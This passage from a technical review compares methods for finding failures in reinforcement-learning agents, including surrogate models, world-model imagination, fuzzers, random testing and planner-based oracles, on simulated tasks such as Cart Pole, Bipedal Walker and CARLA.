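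Replaying recorded failures needs no classifier, and in Parking it triggered 31 failures, more than either version of Indago. In Humanoid it triggered one, fewer than Indago. Biagiola and Tonella also trained agents on easier versions of the tasks, so that the training failures would be of little use later. Replay then found at most two failures per task. For these agents, they replaced the classifier with a model that predicts how close an episode came to failing, measured for example by how far the car strayed from the middle of the road. With this model, Indago found 3, 12 and 10 failures in the three tasks.

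To check whether the failures were avoidable, they also continued training each agent on the failing configurations. In every task, the agent learned to complete them.

Indago's search does not favor finding different kinds of failure. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) adds this in a tool called Indago-Nexus, which uses the same kind of classifier but also scores each configuration on how much it differs from the tests already chosen. Usually no configuration is best on both measures, so the search collects those that can't improve on one without getting worse on the other. From these, it picks the best compromise, where a small gain on one measure would mean a large loss on the other. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (Bhatt, Tjanaka and colleagues, 2022) similarly combines a surrogate with quality-diversity search.

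Bartlett and colleagues grouped failing episodes by the agent's trajectory to count the distinct kinds of failure. In Parking, Indago-Nexus found a median of 7 kinds to Indago's 5, but fewer failures in total (10 instead of 14.5). In DonkeyCar, it found 5.5 kinds instead of 3, but this number varied widely from run to run. In Humanoid, both tools found only one kind. Indago-Nexus reached its first failure 18 to 67 per cent sooner than Indago across the three tasks.

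### Imagining the whole episode

Indago's classifier learns only from each episode's configuration and whether the agent passed. Training the agent also produces a log of its observations, actions and rewards at every step. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this log to train a world model, a network that predicts what happens next from the current state and the agent's action. The surrogate, DreamTest, can produce an imagined episode without the simulator by feeding its predictions back into itself.

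DreamTest adapts a design called a recurrent state-space model. Its internal state has two parts: a memory, h, which carries information from step to step, and a set of numbers, z, which the model draws at random from a distribution that depends on h. Because of the random draws, the same configuration can lead to different imagined episodes. To imagine one, the model does the following:

1. It converts the configuration into an initial memory and draws the first z.
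2. From h and z, it predicts the agent's next action, such as a steering command.
3. It updates h using the predicted action, the previous h and z, and an encoding of the configuration, then draws a new z. The configuration enters at every step so that, for instance, the shape of a distant bend is still available when the imagined car gets there.
4. From the new h and z, it predicts the observation, the reward, the probability that the episode ends at this step, and whether such an ending would be a failure.
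5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches a maximum length.

Training compares the model's predictions with logged episodes. At each step, the model receives the real observation, which it won't have when it scores a new configuration. Training therefore also penalises differences between the z it predicts without the observation and the z it infers with it. The failure prediction is trained only on the last step of each episode, so that an ordinary early state doesn't count as a failure because of a much later crash.

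During scoring, DreamTest takes the actions in step 2 from a part of the model that learned to imitate the logged actions, without querying the agent itself. Weaker versions of the agent took some of those logged actions. On held-out episodes, the imitation accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in the agent's actions in Parking, 79 per cent in Humanoid and 64 per cent in DonkeyCar. If the imitation steers left where the real agent would steer right, the rest of the imagined episode may differ greatly from what would happen with the agent under test. Xu and colleagues mention using the real policy instead as future work.

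The model then needs to turn an imagined episode into a single score. At each step t, it has a probability dₜ that the episode ends there if it has lasted that long, and a failure prediction yₜ. The probability that the episode lasts until step t and then ends is

wₜ = (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) … (1 − dₜ₋₁) × dₜ

and the score of the episode is

w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + w₃y₃ + …

Suppose an imagined episode has three steps, with ending probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 and failure predictions of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3. Each prediction is weighted by the chance that the episode ends at that step, which is 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, so the score is 0.02 + 0.405 + 0.135 = 0.56. Taking the highest prediction would give 0.9, and taking the last would give 0.3, although the episode is just as likely to end at the second step as at the third. DreamTest averages the scores of several imagined episodes. In tests by Xu and colleagues,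 using the highest, last or average prediction instead of the weighted score made the ranking of configurations worse in all three tasks.

They measured the quality of the ranking by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged configurations that really fail, and recall is the share of all failures that the surrogate flags. The AUPRC is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A random ranking scores about the same as the failure rate, which was 0.014 in Parking, 0.066 in Humanoid and 0.128 in DonkeyCar. They then gave each method 50 simulator runs and counted the new failures:

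| Task | AUPRC, best rival | AUPRC, DreamTest | Gain | New failures, best rival | New failures, DreamTest | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.061 | 0.120 | 97% | 11.2 | 14.5 | 29% |
| Humanoid | 0.177 | 0.198 | 12% | 17.6 | 21.5 | 22% |
| DonkeyCar | 0.304 | 0.422 | 39% | 6.8 | 12.2 | 79% |

Neither gain in Humanoid is statistically significant. The largest relative gain in prediction is in Parking, but with an AUPRC of 0.120, most flagged configurations there would still pass. The failure counts for DreamTest and the methods it was compared with come from averaging ten separately trained models. With a single model, DreamTest found 10.2, 12.7 and 7.7 new failures.

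The counts also use the best search procedure for each surrogate in each task, which a tester wouldn't know beforehand. For DreamTest, hill climbing worked best in Parking, while in the other two tasks, scoring 3,000 random configurations and running the top 50 worked best. In DonkeyCar, the genetic algorithm with DreamTest produced 36.8 failures, but 33 were exact copies of failures in the training log, from which the search had started, so only 3.8 were new. Xu and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations counted such copies as discoveries. Indago's 42 failures in DonkeyCar may include copies, because they also came from a genetic algorithm that started from logged failures.

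To test whether imagining episodes helps, Xu and colleagues kept the trained world model but predicted failure directly from its encoding of the configuration. The AUPRC against logged outcomes fell from 0.393 to 0.177 in DonkeyCar and from 0.156 to 0.121 in Parking, but hardly changed in Humanoid. In Humanoid, the configuration is the body's starting posture, which may largely decide whether it falls, whereas a crash on the road depends on a long series of steering decisions.

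The imagined episodes can be wrong in some details and still be useful for ranking configurations. For example, an imagined car sometimes keeps driving after the point where the real one crashed, which lowers the score but may not change the order. Because of such errors, and because training used an artificially high share of failures, a score of 0.56 doesn't mean a 56 per cent chance of failure.

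Training one world model took about 20 minutes for Parking or Humanoid and an hour for DonkeyCar, compared with less than 10 minutes for an Indago-style classifier. The extra time matters little if each simulator run is slow. But the tester needs the step-by-step training log, which someone who receives only the finished agent may not have.

### Evolving whole episodes

Zolfagharian and colleagues search among episodes instead of configurations. Their method, STARLA, treats an episode as a sequence of states and actions, and uses a genetic algorithm to turn recorded episodes into new ones more likely to contain a failure. The search favours episodes with a low return, a high predicted probability of a fault, or actions the agent only narrowly preferred to the alternatives.

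STARLA predicts faults with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. To simplify the forest's input, STARLA groups similar states into abstract states. Two states belong to the same abstract state if, for every action, the agent's Q-values fall in the same interval of width d. With d = 1, a Cart Pole state with Q-values of 41.2 for left and 38.5 for right belongs with one whose values are 41.9 and 38.1. This grouping reduced about 250,000 Cart Pole states to 1,035 abstract ones. The forest's input records only which abstract states occur in an episode, not their order, yet the forest classified 97 per cent of held-out episodes correctly. Accuracy fell to 63 per cent with much narrower intervals and to 77 per cent with much wider ones.

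STARLA creates new episodes in two ways. It can join two old episodes at states that belong to the same abstract state, attaching the end of one episode to the beginning of the other. To save simulator time, it doesn't run the joined episodes during the search. It can also alter one state slightly, such as by changing the angle of the pole. The recorded states after that point no longer apply, so STARLA immediately runs the agent from the altered state to see what follows.

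A joined episode may end in a recorded crash even though no run ever went from that beginning to that end. The agent's Q-values are similar at the join, but the physical states may differ. For example, an agent that doesn't recognise the danger of the track's edge might assign similar Q-values to a cart near the edge and one near the middle, and the joined episode would make the cart jump between them. The agent might also choose different actions from those in the recording. STARLA therefore runs the final episodes with the real agent and counts only the failures that occur.

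In Cart Pole, with a failure defined as the cart leaving the track, an average search used 5,441 runs to check its final and altered episodes, and 2,367 of these runs contained real failures. In Mountain Car, only 466 of 2,948 did. Without these checks, a tester would have reported many failures that never happen. Random testing with the same number of runs found 1,789 failures in Cart Pole and 390 in Mountain Car, so STARLA did better in both. But failures were common in these tasks, with about a third of the random Cart Pole episodes failing, so the results provide little evidence about agents that fail once in thousands of episodes.

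The final check is also somewhat lenient. If the agent departs from the expected action, STARLA shows it the recorded state instead of the simulator's current one and discards the episode only if the agent still chooses differently. Zolfagharian and colleagues justify this by reporting that the cosine distance between the two states was below 0.25 in at least 94 per cent of such cases. However, cosine distance ignores size. Doubling every number in a state produces a state at distance zero from the original, even though a pole leaning at ten degrees is much closer to falling than one leaning at five. Some of the confirmed failures may therefore depend on the agent receiving a false observation.

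### Outcomes that go out of date

Surrogates that learn from a training log have a related problem, because a recorded failure may no longer be a failure of the finished agent. Xu and colleagues call such outcomes stale labels. They ran the finished agents again on most of the logged configurations:

| Task | Configurations run again | Fail became pass | Pass became fail | Failure rate, before and after |
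|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 2.6% → 1.4% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 7.0% → 6.6% |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 11.5% → 12.8% |

In Parking, 91 outcomes changed, or 2 per cent of the total. Of these, 71 were failures that became passes. They made up about 60 per cent of the recorded failures among the configurations run again, which numbered about 118 based on a failure rate of 2.6 per cent. In Humanoid, the failure rate barely changed because about as many passes became failures as failures became passes. Some changes in Humanoid and DonkeyCar may be due to chance, since Biagiola and Tonella found that these simulators don't always give the same result twice.

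Stale labels cast doubt on earlier measurements of how well surrogates predict failures. A surrogate that perfectly reproduced the logged outcomes of these Parking configurations would appear to have 100 per cent precision, yet only about 40 per cent of the configurations it flagged would make the finished agent fail. This problem affects the precision and recall reported for Indago's classifiers, which compare predictions with logged outcomes, but not Indago's failure counts, which come from running the finished agent. DreamTest ranked configurations better than its rivals on average with either set of labels, although its AUPRC in Parking fell from 0.156 to 0.120 with the new labels.

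The older methods already partly account for the agent's progress. Uesato and colleagues give their predictor the training iteration, Indago drops the earliest episodes, and STARLA samples later episodes more often when it trains its random forest. None of these steps identifies which labels are wrong. A tester can find the outdated failure labels with few runs, since Parking had only about 118 recorded failures, of which 71 were outdated. Finding the 20 passes that had become failures took more than 4,400 further runs.

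## How search methods compare with random testing

Random testing needs only an oracle and a way to draw configurations. A search method takes more work, so it is worth using only if it finds more failures in the same time, finds the first one sooner, or finds kinds of failure that random testing misses. Kang and colleagues note that many earlier studies left random testing out of their comparisons.

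### Twelve hours on the same agents

Kang and colleagues compared random testing with MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, SeqDivFuzz, quality-diversity search and Li and colleagues' diffusion model. Each method had 12 hours per task, and the researchers repeated every run five times on the same hardware. The tests varied only the starting position in Mountain Car, 15 numbers describing the course in Bipedal Walker, and 63 numbers describing the drive in CARLA. The agents failed in 1.1, 1.6 and 7.2 per cent of random configurations, respectively. The researchers counted a failure only if a second, more reliable policy completed the same configuration.

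The number of failures a method finds is the number of tests it runs multiplied by the share that fail, its hit rate. The Bipedal Walker results show why both matter:

| Method | Tests run | Failures found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.32% |
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.81% |
| Quality-diversity search | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.56% |
| Diffusion model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 1.04% |
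| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 1.14% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.32% |

MDPFuzz ran 19 per cent fewer tests than random testing but found 49 per cent more failures, because its hit rate was 1.8 times as high. Quality-diversity search had three times the hit rate of random testing but ran less than a third as many tests, so it found slightly fewer failures. With a slower simulator, its extra computation would matter less, and it might find the most failures if its hit rate held up over a shorter search.

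The other three methods had lower hit rates than random testing and ran far fewer tests. CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 failures in all five runs, the same as the number of seeds it started with. Kang and colleagues report that CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard seeds so readily that they ran out of seeds before the 12 hours were over. CureFuzz's total may therefore reflect a limit on how many failures each seed can contribute.

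In Mountain Car, MDPFuzz found 5,861 failures and random testing found 5,731. This 2 per cent difference is about as large as the variation between runs. Quality-diversity search found 5,455, and the other methods found between 1,045 and 1,210.

In CARLA, a single test takes roughly 18 seconds, so every method ran about 2,000 tests and the hit rate largely decided the order:

| Method | Failures found (mean) | Standard deviation | Hit rate |
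|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 291 | 160 | 15.2% |
| Quality-diversity search | 195 | 133 | 9.0% |
| Diffusion model | 188 | 18 | 7.9% |
| Random testing | 157 | 7 | 6.6% |
| CureFuzz | 140 | 58 | 6.3% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 77 | 52 | 3.8% |

MDPFuzz found nearly twice as many failures as random testing on average, but its results varied so much that a single run could easily find fewer. Quality-diversity search's advantage over random testing was small compared with the variation in its results. The diffusion model's advantage was even smaller, but it varied much less. A significance test ranked MDPFuzz above every other method, but it produced a single result for all three tasks together.

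### What a count of unique crashes measures

Kang and colleagues call these failures "unique crashes" and count two crashes as different if the starting configuration or the trajectory differs. Their example is a car that hits the same obstacle from two slightly different positions, once because it misjudged the situation and once because it reacted slowly. But the rule would also count two unique crashes if both had the same cause.

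This rule removes very few failures. Random testing's hit rates for unique crashes were 0.91, 1.81 and 6.61 per cent in the three tasks, close to the agents' ordinary failure rates.

Testers of ordinary software have had the same problem. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) describes an experiment in which a common rule classified 57,142 crashing inputs as unique, based on which parts of the program each had run. Nine patches fixed all of them. Testers of agents have no equivalent check, because further training changes the whole network instead of repairing one fault at a time.

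A count of unique crashes therefore measures how many failing configurations a method can produce in a given time. The count is useful to a developer who wants examples for further training, but it doesn't measure how many separate weaknesses the agent has or how often it would fail in ordinary use.

### Two measures of diversity

Kang and colleagues used a clustering procedure from Bartlett and colleagues to estimate how many kinds of failure each method found. The procedure compresses each failure into a few numbers that preserve most of the variation, then sorts the failures into clusters. It adds another cluster only if this improves the silhouette score by at least 20 per cent; the score measures how well separated the clusters are. Input diversity is the number of clusters among the failing configurations, and output diversity is the number among the trajectories.

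| Method | Bipedal Walker, input | Bipedal Walker, output | CARLA, input | CARLA, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| Quality-diversity search | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Diffusion model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

In CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most failures but the fewest kinds of trajectory. In Bipedal Walker, random testing nearly matched quality-diversity search, which is designed to find varied behaviour. But many of these averages are unreliable. SeqDivFuzz's input diversity of 8.0 has a standard deviation of about 6, and CureFuzz's output diversity of 7.4 has one of about 5. In Mountain Car, every method had an output diversity of 2.0.

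A value of 2.0 is probably the lowest the procedure can return here, since the silhouette score needs at least two clusters. A value of 2.0 doesn't always mean that the failures are alike. Random testing draws from the whole range of configurations, yet its input diversity was 2.0 in every task. If failures are spread evenly without clear gaps, adding clusters hardly improves the silhouette score, so the procedure stops at two.

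Lin and colleagues measured how evenly each method spread its tests by estimating the entropy of 10,000 of them from the distance between each test and its tenth-nearest neighbour. Widely spaced tests get a higher value. In Cart Pole, the entropy was 0.45 for Priority Random Testing (PRT), 0.21 for random testing, −0.31 for both MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, −4.3 for quality-diversity search and −22 for the diffusion model. PRT ranked first and random testing second in all four of their tasks. The measure includes passing tests, so it shows how widely a method searches, not how varied its failures are.

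There is some evidence that the trajectory clusters correspond to real differences. Kang and colleagues examined four falls in Bipedal Walker. In the two from one cluster, the robot became unstable at low speed and fell forward, and in the two from another, it failed to regain its footing and fell backward. Four falls are too few to validate the clusters in general.

They also found that different methods had almost no failing configurations in common, so they recommend combining methods. But exact matches would be rare even between two runs of the same method. Even if each of the 15 settings in Bipedal Walker had only four possible values, as in the version that Mazouni and colleagues used, there would be about a billion configurations, and two runs of random testing of this size would share only about three of their 8,000 failures. Comparing clusters across methods would better test whether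 the methods find different weaknesses.

### Using the failures for repair and monitoring

Kang and colleagues also tried to repair the Bipedal Walker agent by training it further on the failures. The training data consisted of 10,000 single steps from failed episodes and 90,000 from the agent's original training. Each failure step had ten times the weight of an ordinary one, so slightly more than half of the steps used in training came from failures. They then ran the same search on the repaired agent for another 12 hours and tested the agent on 1,000 random configurations, 16 of which the original agent had failed.

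| Source of the failures | Found before repair | Found after repair | Reduction | Failures in 1,000 random configurations | Of these, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity search | 2,418 | 1,414 | 41.5% | 19 | 15 |
| MDPFuzz | 8,952 | 7,203 | 19.5% | 13 | 9 |
| Diffusion model | 773 | 664 | 14.1% | 13 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 85 | 75 | 11.8% | 16 | 14 |
| Random testing | 4,399 | 4,044 | 8.1% | 26 | 20 |
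| CureFuzz | 804 | 804 | 0% | 17 | 13 |

The agent repaired with failures from quality-diversity search failed 19 of the random configurations, up from 16 before the repair, even though this repair seems the most successful. The repair fixed 12 of the original failures and introduced 15 new ones. Repair with failures from MDPFuzz fixed 12 and introduced 9, and repair with random failures fixed 10 and introduced 20. These numbers are small, and even the last imbalance, which is the largest, would arise by chance about one time in ten if the underlying failure rate had not changed.

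The reduction of 41.5 per cent also depends on which method searches the repaired agent. Repairing the agent with failures found by SeqDivFuzz reduced the number of failures that quality-diversity search could then find by 79.5 per cent. Repairs with failures from MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and random testing each reduced that number by more than 50 per cent. By this measure, the failures from quality-diversity search ranked fifth of the six sets of training data.

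Only repair with SeqDivFuzz's failures reduced the number of failures that each of the six search methods found, by between 2.0 and 79.5 per cent, even though SeqDivFuzz had found fewer than 100 failures before repair. Repair with failures from quality-diversity search increased the number that MDPFuzz found by 30.7 per cent, and repair with CureFuzz's failures increased the number that random testing found by 47.8 per cent. The repair results do not include a measure of variation between runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

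The second experiment used the failures to train safety monitors, networks that predict during an episode whether the agent will fail. Each example was a sequence of 25 steps, either the last 25 before the fall in a failed episode or a random stretch of a successful one. The monitors classified between 93 and 100 per cent of examples correctly, even when the test failures came from a different search method from the one used for training.

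These examples were easier than real use would be. In the last 25 steps, the robot may already be falling, so the warning could come too late to help. Failures also made up 30 per cent of the examples, but only 1.6 per cent of ordinary episodes. Many of the monitors raised a false alarm on about 0.24 per cent of safe sequences. If a 300-step episode consists of twelve such sequences, and errors on them are independent, about 3 per cent of safe episodes would trigger an alarm, so false alarms would outnumber failures.

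### Tests needed to find the first failure

Lin and colleagues measured how many tests each method needs to find one failure. This suits agents that fail very rarely, where a single failure may be enough to delay a release. Their agents failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests. The table gives the average number of tests over 20 repetitions:

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
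|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 62.65 | 70.15 | 444.3 | 524.9 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341.4 | 616.1 | 96.0 | 1,268.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2,182.6 | 613.5 | 1,502.4 | 1,116.6 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,616.5 | 566.9 | 656.1 | 1,789.3 |
| Diffusion model | 657.5 | 836.3 | at least 96,192 | 4,008.2 |
| Random testing | 491.5 | 532.8 | 2,177.1 | 1,261.3 |
| Random testing, expected from failure rate | 442 | 610 | 1,786 | 893 |

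The last row provides a check on the measured averages for random testing. If each random test fails with probability p, the first failure takes 1/p tests on average. In Cart Pole, p is 226 in 100,000, which gives 442 tests, close to the measured 491.5. The number of tests varies so much from run to run that an average over 20 runs is typically off by about 22 per cent. Three of the four measured averages are within this margin. The Humanoid average is 41 per cent higher than the failure rate implies, so random testing was probably unlucky there. On Humanoid, PRT needed 58 per cent fewer tests than random testing did in the experiment, but only 41 per cent fewer than random testing would need on average at that failure rate.

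PRT's advantage in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander was much too large to be due to chance. In Humanoid, its advantage over CureFuzz and quality-diversity search was not statistically significant. In Mountain Car, MDPFuzz needed the fewest tests, but PRT took less time (2.2 seconds versus 4.7).

However, MDPFuzz's average of 96.0 tests leaves out the 2,000 passing configurations that Lin and colleagues gave both MDPFuzz and CureFuzz as seeds. With this preparation included, MDPFuzz needed about 2,100 tests, roughly as many as random testing. In Mountain Car, 2,000 random tests would contain at least one failure about two times out of three, so a tester with no existing seeds would often find a failure before the fuzzer started. The figures for quality-diversity search already include its preparation.

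In Cart Pole, MDPFuzz did much worse than random testing, even without counting the preparation. MDPFuzz starts from passing configurations and alters them slightly. Since passing configurations tend to cluster, the altered ones are likely to pass too, whereas random testing keeps trying new parts of the range. The return also gives the fuzzer no guidance in Cart Pole, but this alone would only make it as slow as random testing.

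### Does MDPFuzz's familiarity check help?

*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* compares MDPFuzz with a simpler fuzzer that uses only the return, to test whether MDPFuzz's familiarity check, also called coverage guidance, helps it find more failures.

They began with the original code, which contained several errors. In a task called Coop Navi, where several agents must reach landmarks without colliding, the program stored each episode's final state in the corpus instead of its starting state. In Bipedal Walker, about 20 per cent of the alterations changed nothing. The code included the simpler fuzzer only for Bipedal Walker, and computing familiarity scores that it didn't use slowed that fuzzer down.

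After correcting the errors, the replicators found that the simpler fuzzer did better than MDPFuzz in three of the four original tasks. MDPFuzz still did better in the fourth, CARLA. In Coop Navi, they could reproduce MDPFuzz's original advantage only while errors remained in the code, which suggests that those errors had affected the published results.

They then rewrote both fuzzers from the published description and added three tasks and random testing. Each method had 5,000 tests, including those used to prepare the corpus. The simpler fuzzer found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz in all seven tasks, with 33 per cent more in CARLA and 175 per cent more in ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance task. Computing familiarity more than doubled MDPFuzz's total running time in every task except CARLA. The replicators also tried 20 combinations of settings for the mixture models, but none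 made the familiarity check worthwhile, and they recommend leaving it out.

Both fuzzers did better than random testing in six of the seven tasks and about as well as random testing in Lunar Lander. To explain the Lunar Lander result, the replicators tested that agent from four million evenly spaced starts. The failures were concentrated in certain areas, which should have helped a fuzzer, so the replicators suspect a weakness in searching by small alterations.

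The advantage over random testing also varies between studies. In an experiment by Mazouni and colleagues, also with 5,000 tests per method, MDPFuzz found 17 per cent more failures than random testing in Bipedal Walker but 27 per cent fewer in Taxi, where it had beaten random testing in the replication. MAP-Elites found 30 per cent more failures than random testing in Bipedal Walker and 12 per cent more in Taxi.

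### Why the rankings disagree

MDPFuzz found the most failures in the study by Kang and colleagues, but Lin and colleagues found it slower than random testing in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. One reason is that Kang and colleagues counted failures over 12 hours, while Lin and colleagues measured how quickly each method found its first failure. A slow start has little effect on a 12-hour count. If MDPFuzz had needed 2,000 tests to find its first failure in Bipedal Walker, those would have been less than 1 per cent of its tests. Speed to first failure, however, does not reflect what a method does afterwards.

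The two studies also used different versions of MDPFuzz. Kang and colleagues chose an updated version because of the replication's findings. They don't state whether it included the familiarity check, which more than doubles the running time. It probably didn't, because it ran 81 per cent as many Bipedal Walker tests as random testing. Lin and colleagues kept the check in every task except Humanoid. In Cart Pole, their version took 466 seconds on average to find a failure, compared with 15 for random testing.

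The comparison also depends on the agent being tested. Both studies used Mountain Car, but Lin and colleagues' agent failed about one-twentieth as often as Kang and colleagues' agent. In Kang and colleagues' study, MDPFuzz needed 76 tests per failure and random testing needed 109. In Lin and colleagues' study, MDPFuzz needed 96 tests to find the first failure and random testing needed 2,177, not counting preparation. When failures are rarer, a search guided by low returns can save many more tests.

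The Cart Pole results suggest that the choice of seeds matters too. The replication found MDPFuzz better than random testing there, while Lin and colleagues found it almost five times slower than random testing. The replication's algorithm puts all its initial random configurations into the corpus, including those that fail. Only seeds at or next to a failure have any sensitivity in Cart Pole, so the fuzzer would concentrate on those. Lin and colleagues started with only passing configurations, which gave the fuzzer far fewer such seeds.

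## Judging whether a better policy would have avoided the failure

A list of failing configurations doesn't show which failures were the agent's fault. Steinmetz and colleagues tested neural policies on planning tasks, which are puzzles with exact rules, such as moving blocks into a given arrangement. They generated test states with random moves, ran the policy from each one, and checked whether the states where it failed had any solution. In Floortile, where robots paint a floor and cannot cross painted tiles, only 4.6 per cent of the failing states had a solution on average, compared with 1.1 per cent in Matching Blocksworld and none in Spanner. A tester who blamed the policy for every failure in these three tasks would have been wrong about almost all of them. Random moves can easily lead into a dead end, though, so the figures might be different for states that the policy reaches by itself.

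### When a state counts as a bug

Steinmetz and colleagues begin by choosing a testing objective, a function that gives a value V^π(s) to policy π when it starts in state s. V∗(s) is the best value that any policy could achieve from there. The state s is a bug in π if

|V^π(s) − V∗(s)| > 0

The left-hand side is the gap, which is the regret if V is the expected return. The absolute value lets the definition also cover objectives where lower is better, such as the number of moves. For failure testing in a deterministic task, V is 1 if the run avoids the failure and 0 if it doesn't, so a bug is a state from which the agent fails but another policy would not.

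The definition applies to states because checking actions one at a time can miss a bug. Suppose a robot has to eventually leave a pair of connected rooms, each with its own exit, but its policy always moves it to the other room. Each move belongs to some optimal policy, because the robot can still leave through the exit of the room it enters. But under this policy the robot never leaves, so both rooms are bugs.

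When chance affects the outcome, whether a state is a bug can depend on the objective. Jain and colleagues use the worst case, so a policy is safe in a state only if no possible run from that state becomes unsafe. In the earlier Cart Pole example with random gusts, even the best policy fails in 5 per cent of episodes from state C. Under the worst-case objective, no policy is safe in C, so C is not a bug, even though the agent fails there six times as often as the best policy. If policies are judged by expected outcomes instead, C is a bug with a gap of 0.25.

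### Confirming a bug without the best policy

Testers rarely know V∗, but they may be able to bound it. An optimistic bound is a value that no policy can beat, and a pessimistic bound is one that the best policy is certain to match or beat. The value of any real policy is a pessimistic bound, because the best policy does at least as well.

Let f be the agent's failure probability from a state. If the lowest failure probability that any policy could reach lies between l (the optimistic bound) and u (the pessimistic bound), then

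f − u ≤ regret ≤ f − l

and the regret is never below zero. With the earlier rival at C and some other invented figures, states B and C look like this:

| State | Agent's failure probability | Optimistic bound | Failure probability of a rival policy | Possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0 to 0.05 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.18 to 0.28 |

The rival policy's result confirms that C is a bug. No rival can show this for B, because every policy fails there at least 80 per cent of the time. The rival's 85 per cent failure rate doesn't rule out a bug either, since a poor rival could fail that often even in a state where the best policy failed in only 10 per cent of episodes.

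The optimistic bound shows that a better policy could have prevented few of the agent's failures at B. The bound might come from a calculation that, three times out of four, a gust knocks the pole past the limit before any push can take effect. Every policy would then fail at least 75 per cent of the time, so the agent's regret is at most 0.05.

Researchers have developed many optimistic bounds for planning problems, so Steinmetz and colleagues asked whether these could help confirm bugs. An optimistic bound for a single state can't confirm a bug, because even the best policy may fall short of the bound and do no better than the agent. Comparing two states looks more promising. Suppose the agent needs 10 moves to reach the goal from state s₀ and 50 from a nearby state s. If a tester could show that the shortest solutions from the two states differ in length by fewer than 40 moves, then s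 must have a solution of fewer than 50 moves.

To show this, the tester needs an upper limit u(s) on the shortest solution from s and a lower limit l(s₀) on the shortest solution from s₀, with u(s) − l(s₀) < 40. The agent solves s₀ in 10 moves, so l(s₀) is at most 10 and u(s) must be below 50. This upper limit confirms the bug by itself. Steinmetz and colleagues prove that whenever such a comparison succeeds, the upper limit alone suffices. The tester therefore always needs an upper limit below the length of the agent's solution, which usually means finding a better solution.

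One of their oracles looks for such a solution by trying all sequences of up to two moves and then letting the agent continue. They ran it on six tasks in which the agent can undo the effects of any move, so every state has a solution and every failure is a bug. The oracle confirmed between 20 and 98 per cent of the failures as bugs, depending on the task. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) instead builds oracles from easier versions of a situation.

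### Searching for a solution with a planner

Searching the task itself is a more thorough way to find a better solution. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025) do this with a tool called AIProbe in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*. Differential testing means giving two programs the same input and comparing the results, in this case the agent and a planner that looks for any sequence of actions that completes the task safely. AIProbe reports an agent error if the planner succeeds where the agent failed, and an environment error if the planner finds that no solution exists.

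The planner has no information about the agent's network or the simulator's rules. It estimates how many actions separate the current state from the goal, tries several random action sequences of that length in the simulator, and continues from the states they lead to. If a sequence ends in a crash or another forbidden state, the planner goes back a step. If this search finds nothing, AIProbe tries a breadth-first search, which goes through all possible sequences, shortest first.

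Mehta and colleagues generated 10,000 tasks in each of several environments. With a limit of 30 minutes per task, the planner's own search gave these results:

| Environment | Solution found | Judged impossible | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 9,977 | 22 | 1 |
| Coop Navi (three agents reaching landmarks) | 9,939 | 34 | 27 |
| Lava (crossing a grid with deadly squares) | 3,062 | 6,938 | 0 |
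| Flappy Bird (flying through gaps between pipes) | 1,472 | 817 | 7,711 |

In Lava, the standard agent failed in about 6,800 tasks, and a better policy would not have avoided any of these failures. A method that only counts failures would have ranked this agent among the worst.

If the simulator is deterministic, finding a solution proves that the task is possible. A verdict that the task is impossible is less certain, because the planner can run out of sampled sequences without having tried every possible one. In Flappy Bird, breadth-first search alone could show only 20 tasks to be impossible in 30 minutes, so most of the 817 verdicts probably rely on the sampled search, and some of those tasks may have had solutions.

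A planner's solution can also be an unfair standard for the agent. The planner can try an action in the simulator, see the result and go back, while the agent has to decide from what it observes. The planner may therefore solve a task that no policy with those observations could solve reliably. Mehta and colleagues deliberately count such cases as agent errors because they want to expose information missing from the agent's observations. An agent that could not sense lava failed in about 2,100 solvable tasks.

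AIProbe can expose a faulty reward because it checks whether the agent completes the task, not how much reward it collects. In Coop Navi, the standard agents made 98 errors on average, while agents trained without a penalty for collisions made about 3,400. But AIProbe does not flag an agent that completes its task by a needlessly long route.

The planner also needs the same actions to have the same effects every time. Bipedal Walker's physics engine doesn't guarantee this. The standard agent failed in about 7,900 of 10,000 tasks there, and Mehta and colleagues could not tell which failures were due to the agent's errors and which were due to impossible tasks.

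### Comparing the agent with another trained policy

Using a second trained policy instead takes much less computation, because checking a failure requires only one more episode. When Kang and colleagues compared search methods, they counted a failure only if a validation policy completed the same configuration. For each task, they chose the separately trained policy with the lowest failure rate they could find. The validation policies for Mountain Car and Bipedal Walker never failed in random tests, while the one for the CARLA driving simulator failed in 2.5 per cent of them, compared with 7.2 per cent for the agent being tested.

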